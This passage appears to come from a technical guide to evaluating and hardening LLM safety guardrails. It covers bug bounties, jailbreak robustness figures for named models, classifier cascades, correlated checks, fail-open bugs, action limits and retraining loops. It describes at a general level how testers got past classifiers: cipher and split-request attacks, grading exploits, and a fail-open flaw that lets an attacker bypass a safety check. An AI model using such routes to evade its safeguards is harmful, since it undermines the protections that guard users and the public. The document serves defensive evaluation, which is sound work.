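4. A language model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new ones, and these join the training data.
5. The developers add a pool of harmless text and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole collection.

Without the permitted half of the list, the classifier would learn to refuse anything that mentions chemicals. A written list also lets the developers respond quickly to a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data.

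The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the model once the estimate passed a threshold. In tests, detection at a fixed false alarm rate generally improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more variety in step 3.

### A bug bounty and a public demo

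Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for faults they report. They invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 took part. Each tester had to find a single method to get a guarded Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The testers knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

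No tester got answers to all ten questions. Of 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, and none contained full-detail answers to more than five. The best tester got full-detail answers to six questions across all of their reports.

The highest scores mostly came from exploiting the grading. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that collected points through volume. One report's apparent complete success came from a software error that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would have missed that error.

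Anthropic describes the testing effort as more than 3,000 hours. Sharma and colleagues calculated a central estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, based on usage logs and the testers' own reports.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for deployment. The figures usually given for the 2025 classifiers, a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals and 23.7% more computation, belong to an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. That version cut the success rate of about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of topics, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic. No single system had both gone through the months of human testing and shown a low refusal rate.

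Anthropic soon tested a version of the classifiers focused on chemical weapons in a public demo. According to its announcement of the classifiers (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demo over a week in February. No one got the model to answer all eight of the challenge's questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their four methods to be a universal jailbreak and paid the four a total of $55,000.

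The demo was easier to attack than a live service in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have studied the accounts that kept triggering them and updated the system.

### Reading the answer in context at low cost

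Cunningham and colleagues introduced the exchange classifier because the 2025 design missed attacks that get the model to answer in a code defined in the request, and attacks that split a request into harmless-looking pieces. A split request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it.

The exchange classifier was expensive, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. In the first such design, a small model screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. If the small model costs a third as much per conversation as the larger one, the average cost is

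1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

of running the larger model on everything. The small model accounts for 77% of that, so a cheaper first check offers the largest remaining saving. The first check can also afford many false alarms, because a flag sends the conversation to the second check instead of refusing it. Its misses are more serious, since the second check never examines those conversations.

In the final version, an activation probe does the screening. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

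Training a probe to work while an answer is still appearing poses a problem, because each training label covers a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. With ordinary training, the two labels would pull the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw score over the last 16 tokens, which stops one odd token from triggering an alarm. Then they weight the training error at each position t by

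wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at position t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores. (It is not the detection threshold here.) The harmless opening gets almost no weight, so the probe can score it as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a high weight, which is appropriate because a single alarm can interrupt an answer.

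When the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

On about 7,000 earlier attempts by testers, this type of combination let through fewer attacks than either part alone. The probe's and classifier's scores were less alike than those of two classifiers, so their mistakes overlapped less. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used to measure the result, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on new attacks, but equal weights did almost as well.

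### What later testers found

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with human attackers. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions and those answers had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
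| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate request and answer checks | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small model, then larger model | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. No attack got all eight answers, even at the half-detail standard. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

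The 0.050% refusal rate, about one query in 2,000, comes from a month in which the system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the older design as retested for the 2026 paper. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. A guardrail that covers only weapons can also reach a low rate more easily, because few conversations come near the subject. People who work near that subject will notice the guardrail more, as the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

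The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness, because the vulnerability counts are small and the tests differed. If the oldest and newest systems were equally robust, 14 vulnerabilities spread at random over their queries would leave one or none on the newest system about 15% of the time. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their marking schemes, and lowered the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. The marking schemes would have helped attackers, while the lower rewards may have discouraged people from submitting partial successes.

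Testers found universal jailbreaks for the earlier systems. Four got answers to every question from the system with separate checks, after 27 hours on average, and one did so from the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. In the first bounty, testers had spent more than 3,000 hours on the same basic design without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused 44% of traffic, while the retested one refused 0.073%. The threshold probably explains much of the difference in robustness.

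The result for the third system depended heavily on who tested it. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention the experts' success only in a footnote.

### Failures short of a universal jailbreak

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the first bounty's goal because he thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The prototype failed by that standard, since testers got useful answers to several questions.

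Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making the weapons they are concerned about takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of those steps. They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If every step needs one, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the model assumes that the steps are independent, and a real attacker can try a different method for each question or look up a missing step elsewhere. Their argument is reasonable for a beginner building a weapon, but much weaker for an expert who lacks one detail or for harms that need only a single answer.

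Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity that gives partial credit. It scores how far an attack takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily a person could put it to use, and how easily they could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. An attack that adds nothing to existing tools is level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects it.

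A shared scale might also settle some public disputes. Within days of Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a security researcher claimed to have broken its safety controls. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass the model's classifiers. Both could be right if the researcher got the model to write something the classifiers were never meant to block.

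### Deployed models in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests companies' safeguards with its own experts and has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards on biological misuse and over 7 hours to get past the other's. The institute attributes the greater effort to safety training, extra monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster fixes for reported jailbreaks.

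That improvement hasn't reached every model or topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, the speaker says jailbreaking took about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others. It took about ten minutes for requests that companies had not specially defended against. More capable models were not generally more robust. Across the models in one public competition, a standard measure of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

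In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is close to the earlier seven hours, but the topic is different and the article doesn't state how many requests the attack worked on, so the two figures can't show whether safeguards improved or declined in between.

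Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured effort in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the nonprofit research group FAR.AI. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from mostly public components and 500 more with expert guidance, then ran all 1,500 on four models in July 2026. They call an attack universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous domains.

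| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Average cost to find one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini, so a cost estimate based on random search greatly overstates what a skilled attacker would need to spend. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two models it covers. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks is still consistent with up to about three in 1,000 being universal.

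The test also left out every method that revises an attack in response to the model, so it is a large fixed test. It is good evidence that Grok's and Gemini's safeguards were weak, but for the other two models it gives only an upper bound on their robustness.

An adaptive test of Fable 5 gave less favourable results. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and three models voted on whether each apparent success was real. According to the study's abstract, the most effective attack succeeded on 11.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and the highest success rate against Fable 5 was 6.1%. Successful attacks covered every category and usually took one or two revisions, with no human expert involved.

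The two studies are compatible. Timm and colleagues looked for one attack that works on most requests in a dangerous domain, while the automated study let the attacker tailor an attack to each request and covered a wider range of harms. Fable 5 could do well on the first test and still give a harmful answer to one request in sixteen on the second. Anthropic's strictest classifiers also cover only some kinds of harm. The company says it set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block more borderline requests than earlier models did, accepting more false alarms as a result.

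### Hours to success as a degradation curve

Attacker effort gives text guardrails a horizontal axis much like the size of the pixel changes for images. The curve shows the share of testers who have not yet beaten the guardrail after t hours. Some testers give up early, and counting them as if they had continued would make the guardrail look too strong. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a trial, and their usual estimate works here:

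S(t) = Πᵢ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all success times up to t

where dᵢ is the number of testers who succeed at time i and nᵢ is the number still trying just before it. Suppose ten people attack a guardrail. One succeeds after 10 hours, four give up at 20, one succeeds at 40, and the remaining four stop at 60. Simple counting suggests that the guardrail holds against 80% of testers. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, because only five people were still trying when the second success came. The average time to success is 25 hours, a figure that leaves out the eight people who never succeeded.

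Published results usually give total hours, or the average or shortest time to success, and each can mislead. The first bounty's 4,720 hours averaged about 26 per active tester. The universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours, so a test made up of many short efforts could easily miss an attack that one persistent person would find. A test with no successes also doesn't rule out an attack that a small team could find within weeks. If every hour had the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, finding none in 1,736 hours would still be consistent with a rate of about one every 580 hours, less than a month's work for a team of four.

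The amount of attack in an hour of testing also varies. The testers of Anthropic's final 2026 system averaged about 114 queries an hour, so many of them were presumably using programs. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A figure measured in expert hours can therefore go out of date even if the guardrail hasn't changed.

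The largest problem with measuring hours to success is that it captures only the first discovery. The institute's 10-minute result used a vulnerability that was already public, whereas the 7-hour result required a new jailbreak. If whoever found that jailbreak had posted it online, other attackers might have succeeded in minutes until the company blocked it.

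## Limiting the damage when the guardrail is wrong

Attackers have found a way past almost every guardrail in published tests, so an operator has to plan for misses. How much damage a miss does depends on whether a person sees it, whether another check catches it, what the assistant can do, and how soon the operator repairs the guardrail. Each of these protections has a drawback, usually wrongly refused requests, delay or staff time.

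### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

An operator can let the guardrail decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a reviewer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* measured the benefit when no one was attacking the guardrail. When a guardrail referred the half of the cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the other half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% overall. Reviewers would therefore receive about 14 of the 17 errors in every 100 cases.

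Few services could review half their traffic. For a service with 100,000 requests a day, that would take about 100 reviewers working eight-hour days, at one minute per case. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a separate model to estimate whether each guardrail verdict is right. If an operator accepted a 10% error rate among unreviewed verdicts, about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts could be used without review, and people would have to check the rest.

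A small team needs a rule for which cases to review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) studies this problem for LLM answers, where the aim is to avoid ranking wrong information too low to be reviewed. Guardrail verdicts can reasonably be ranked by the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. A verdict with a 10% chance of releasing a customer's bank details should come before one with a 40% chance of releasing a rude joke.

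The operator also has to decide whether to hold or release an answer while it waits for review. Holding it makes the user wait but means reviewers can prevent harm, whereas after a release they can only discover it. Review doesn't help with harmful content that the guardrail confidently classifies as safe, because that content never enters the queue.

How a test counts cases referred for review can reverse its conclusions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested four LLM judges and a set of written rules on actions proposed by AI agents, 560 of which should have been blocked. One judge sent 47 of the 560 to review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if review counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on this choice, each time in favour of the judge that referred the most cases. The higher miss rate applies if nobody reviews the referred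 cases.

### Two checks that each miss 10%

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, both miss 10% and the second check adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

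Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 10%, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so even a correlation of 0.3 raises it from 1% to 3.7%.

To measure the overlap, a tester runs both checks on the same attacked requests, at the thresholds in use, and counts the requests that both miss. Suppose each check misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. Independent errors would produce about 10 shared misses. If there are 40, the second check misses 40% of the attacks that get past the first, and ρ is 0.33. The test has to be fairly large, because with only 100 attacks the tester would have to distinguish one shared miss from four.

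Yang found that two Claude models used as judges tended to miss the same dangerous actions. Each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The written rules, which search an action's text for 174 patterns without using a model, missed 13.4%. Only 1.3% of dangerous actions got past both the rules and one of those judges, about what independence predicts.

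Guardrails built on the same model or data may miss the same attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. Guardrails trained on the same examples also have the same gaps, which may be why ciphers defeated most of the models Bassani and Sanchez tested.

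Choosing judges from different companies helped little in Yang's test. Some attacks are hard for any check to catch, and this alone makes different checks miss the same attacks. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explains, because the estimate ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method. To control for it, Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the same attack method on a model with no safeguards. Successes in separate runs already had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests were easy to get answered every time. No pair of their seven safeguards had a correlation clearly above that.

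Yang's result for rules plus a judge has limits too. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for, and the test included no attackers who adapted to them. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

A check's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, their miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extension caught nothing that the original rules plus a panel of three judges would have missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself, yet for each panel of three judges, it caught two or three that the panel had failed to stop.

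Safeguards can also interact when combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed put their seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Based on separate measurements, the system should have refused 60% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but it refused 83%. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or its surroundings, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. With six of the safeguards running together, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 47% expected from separate measurements.

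The seventh, a guard classifier, provided most of the protection. It cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second attack method succeeded 19% of the time with one-thirtieth as many attempts. In the 2025 STACK study, researchers defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in turn. Overlap measured on fixed attacks is therefore a best-case estimate, so the tester should also attack the assembled system.

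### When a check returns no verdict

A guardrail may time out, lose its connection, or return output the surrounding software can't parse. The software then has to either allow the request (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. The check uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the call to the model fails, the code allows the action, so an attacker who can cause such a failure doesn't need to fool the model. Two later safeguards would block the action if they received an error, but the first check has already turned each failure into an ordinary approval.

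*PolicyGuard* (2026) takes the opposite approach for a guardrail that stops coding agents from leaking confidential data. The guardrail blocks the prompt if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns an unrecognised answer or can't be reached. The reasoning is that a leak can't be undone, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

Failing closed turns every technical fault into a refusal. If 0.2% of checks fail and an agent needs 20 checks per task, about 4% of tasks stop needlessly. Retrying fixes isolated faults but not an outage. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lets LLM-controlled robots take a short list of actions when the check is down, such as stopping or asking a person for help. Similarly, an office assistant could still save drafts during an outage but not send messages or make payments.

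Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks even when the classifier is right, and they recommend testing the system end to end. A tester can disconnect the guardrail, delay its reply or replace the reply with nonsense, and record what the system does each time.

### Limiting actions and attempts

Limits on what an assistant can do contain the damage even when every check misses an attack. Suppose an assistant that pays expense claims can approve up to $200 per claim without a manager. If a receipt contains a hidden instruction to pay $50,000, the payment system rejects the payment, because ordinary code enforces the limit and no wording in the receipt can change it. An attacker who stays within the limit and gets 30 payments through before anyone notices takes at most $6,000. The limit also delays legitimate claims, so an employee with a $900 hotel bill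 has to wait for a manager.

Forbidding actions such as payments and deletions protects against prompt injection better than against jailbreaks. It doesn't help when a jailbreak elicits an answer that is itself harmful, such as instructions for a weapon.

A hosted service can also act on repeated attempts, but a rule such as suspending an account after three flagged requests in a month will suspend some innocent users. Suppose the guardrail wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, independently of each other. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month then has about an 8% chance of at least three flags. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the chance is about 1.4%. In practice, flags aren't independent, and a toxicologist would collect them much faster than other users. A human review of the account, or a stricter threshold for it, is therefore a safer response to the third flag than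 automatic suspension.

### Flagging partial steps

Engineers use a factor of safety when they design a bridge to carry more than its expected load. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a guardrail meant only to stop a model from helping anyone build a bomb.

The first judge was a model prompted to flag only answers detailed enough to be clearly dangerous. It missed some answers that people had rated as real help. The second judge's prompt flags individual sub-tasks, long before the content reaches the dangerous level, so content that an attack makes look somewhat less harmful than it is may still be flagged. The second judge also blocks the answer whenever its own reply departs from the expected format, because an attack may have caused the departure.

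The second judge caught the kind of answer that the first had missed. It wrongly refused only 0.12% of AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests. But few everyday requests mention explosives, so it could wrongly refuse a mining engineer or a chemistry teacher much more often. The two judges also ran on different models, which may explain part of the improvement. One of 321 published jailbreaks still beat the second judge consistently, evidently by shifting its assessment much further than the small shifts a margin protects against.

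Two of the researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Jesse Mu, later worked on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, where the same trade-off appeared on a larger scale. The prototype refused far more traffic than a later version of the same basic design, and it also resisted testers better. The two versions differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much robustness a given number of extra refusals adds.

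### Hardening a guardrail by training

A developer can also train the guardrail to resist attacks. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, added small trainable parts to Llama Guard and left the original model unchanged. The first part corrects the numbers that represent each token before the model processes them:

x̃ = x + γΔ(x)

where x is the original representation, Δ is a small network that learns the correction, and γ controls its size. Training starts with γ near zero, so the guardrail initially behaves as before. Other added parts adjust which tokens the model gives weight to. The additions increase the model's size by less than 0.1% and its running time by about 2%. Lv and colleagues trained them on 300 ordinary examples and 300 attacked ones.

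The table gives the accuracy of Llama Guard 3 8B on three public test sets, with the attacked figures averaged over twelve attack methods.

| Test set | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 100% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 100% | 92% |

(The paper's text puts the unhardened accuracy at 3% or less, but its own AdvBench results average 22%.)

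The gain is very large, but the training examples came from the same three test sets and covered the same broad kinds of attack. The paper doesn't state whether the attacks were recomputed against the hardened guardrail, as an adaptive attacker would do. It also doesn't report how the hardened guardrail treats harmless text with the same alterations, so some of the gain could come from flagging odd text. The weakest results, 66% and 73%, were on AdvBench requests that an attack had rewritten as whole sentences.

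The eight-point loss on ordinary inputs is serious. Accuracy started at 100% because Lv and colleagues kept only examples that Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a person all labelled the same way. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the hardened guardrail missed 8% of the plain harmful requests it had previously caught. On harmless traffic, an error rate near 8% would be too high for most services. The loss may be avoidable. Pinneri and Louizos slightly raised ordinary accuracy when they trained guardrails to score paraphrases alike, although paraphrases are a milder test.

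### Retraining after a new attack

Hardening prepares a guardrail for known kinds of attack, but the operator also needs a way to find and repair misses on new ones. In the SecWest conference talk *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes a loop in which AI agents continually invent attacks and try them on the live guardrail. The next round of training includes both confirmed misses and harmless prompts that the guardrail wrongly blocked. A new version ships only if detection does not drop and false alarms stay within a set limit. People still have to sort through large numbers of machine-generated findings.

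Ming and colleagues published the thresholds for such a gate at Sangfor. A retrained guardrail goes into production if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on every earlier threat. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. A guardrail with results in between gets an extra stage of training. After two failures, a person takes over.

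This gate is looser than a direct limit on false alarms. On a balanced test set, a guardrail that catches every attack can reach an F1 of 95 while flagging 10% of harmless prompts. The gate also allows a five-point loss in every round, and these losses could add up. Neither problem appeared on the two threats for which Ming and colleagues give both error rates. Detection of gambling requests rose from 43% to 99% while false alarms fell from 18% to 1.5%, and false alarms on harmless role-play fell from 67% to under 2%.

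The same work has the best evidence on recovery time. Repairing the guardrail took 16 hours for most threats, including about two hours of human work, and 24 hours when the repair needed the extra training stage. Sangfor's staff had previously taken 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the training examples are also weak in that language.

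Those hours don't include the time before anyone notices the attack. The system needs at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique, or a cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations, and a person then has to confirm the threat. Ming and colleagues keep this human step partly so that attackers can't feed misleading examples into the training. The total damage is roughly

successful attacks = successes per hour × (hours to notice + hours to repair)

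If an attack succeeds 20 times an hour, it will succeed 320 times during a 16-hour repair and 1,300 times during a 65-hour repair. If nobody notices the attack for five days, that adds 2,400 successes in either case, so detecting the attack sooner can matter more than training faster.

Automatic detection of new threats is still unreliable. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that updates itself when it detects unfamiliar input. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, it never adapted to two of the new kinds of harm, because requests for them looked like ordinary text. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead updates its information about attacks on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, partly from popular public datasets. It may therefore lack information about an unpublished attack until its own use reveals it. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that developers who rely only on synthetic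 tests can overfit to them, so people should periodically attack each guardrail even if every release passes its required tests.

### A test record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers developers a template for assessing safeguards against misuse, based on the five principles in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that connects test results to a claim about safety.

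The shorter record below is for one guardrail and the system around it. An evaluator should fill in every row, writing "not tested" where that is true. The first row records which version replied, because Yang requested one Claude model and received an older one in 50 of 112 batches.

| Item | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| System | Guardrail version that actually replied, main model, policy, prompt template, text cleaning, test dates |
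| Claim | Harms, languages, media and types of attacker covered |
| Threshold | Its value, and the harmless text used to set it |
| Attacks | Sources, number, and share written after the guardrail's release |
| Attackers | Experience, what they could see, and the attempts, hours and money allowed |
| Detection without attack | Number caught out of number tested, with a 95% interval |
| Detection under attack | The same at each attack strength, the largest single drop, and the rate when the attacker picks the best variant |
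| Attack success rate | The definition used, the result, and the result of a repeat run with unchanged text |
| Widest attack | Share of requests on which the most general single attack works |
| False alarms | Rates on ordinary traffic, on harmless look-alikes, and on harmless inputs altered in the same way as the attacks |
| Confidence | Share of misses that would have gone to a reviewer |
| Review | Share of traffic referred, waiting time, and miss rates with referrals counted both as caught and as missed |
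| Combined checks | Misses shared on the same inputs, and share of attacks that pass the assembled system |
| Missing verdicts | What happens after a timeout, an empty reply and an unreadable reply |
| Limits | Actions the assistant can take without approval, the rule for suspending accounts, and how often it hits harmless users |
| Recovery | Hours from first success to notice and from notice to repair, with detection and false alarms before and after |
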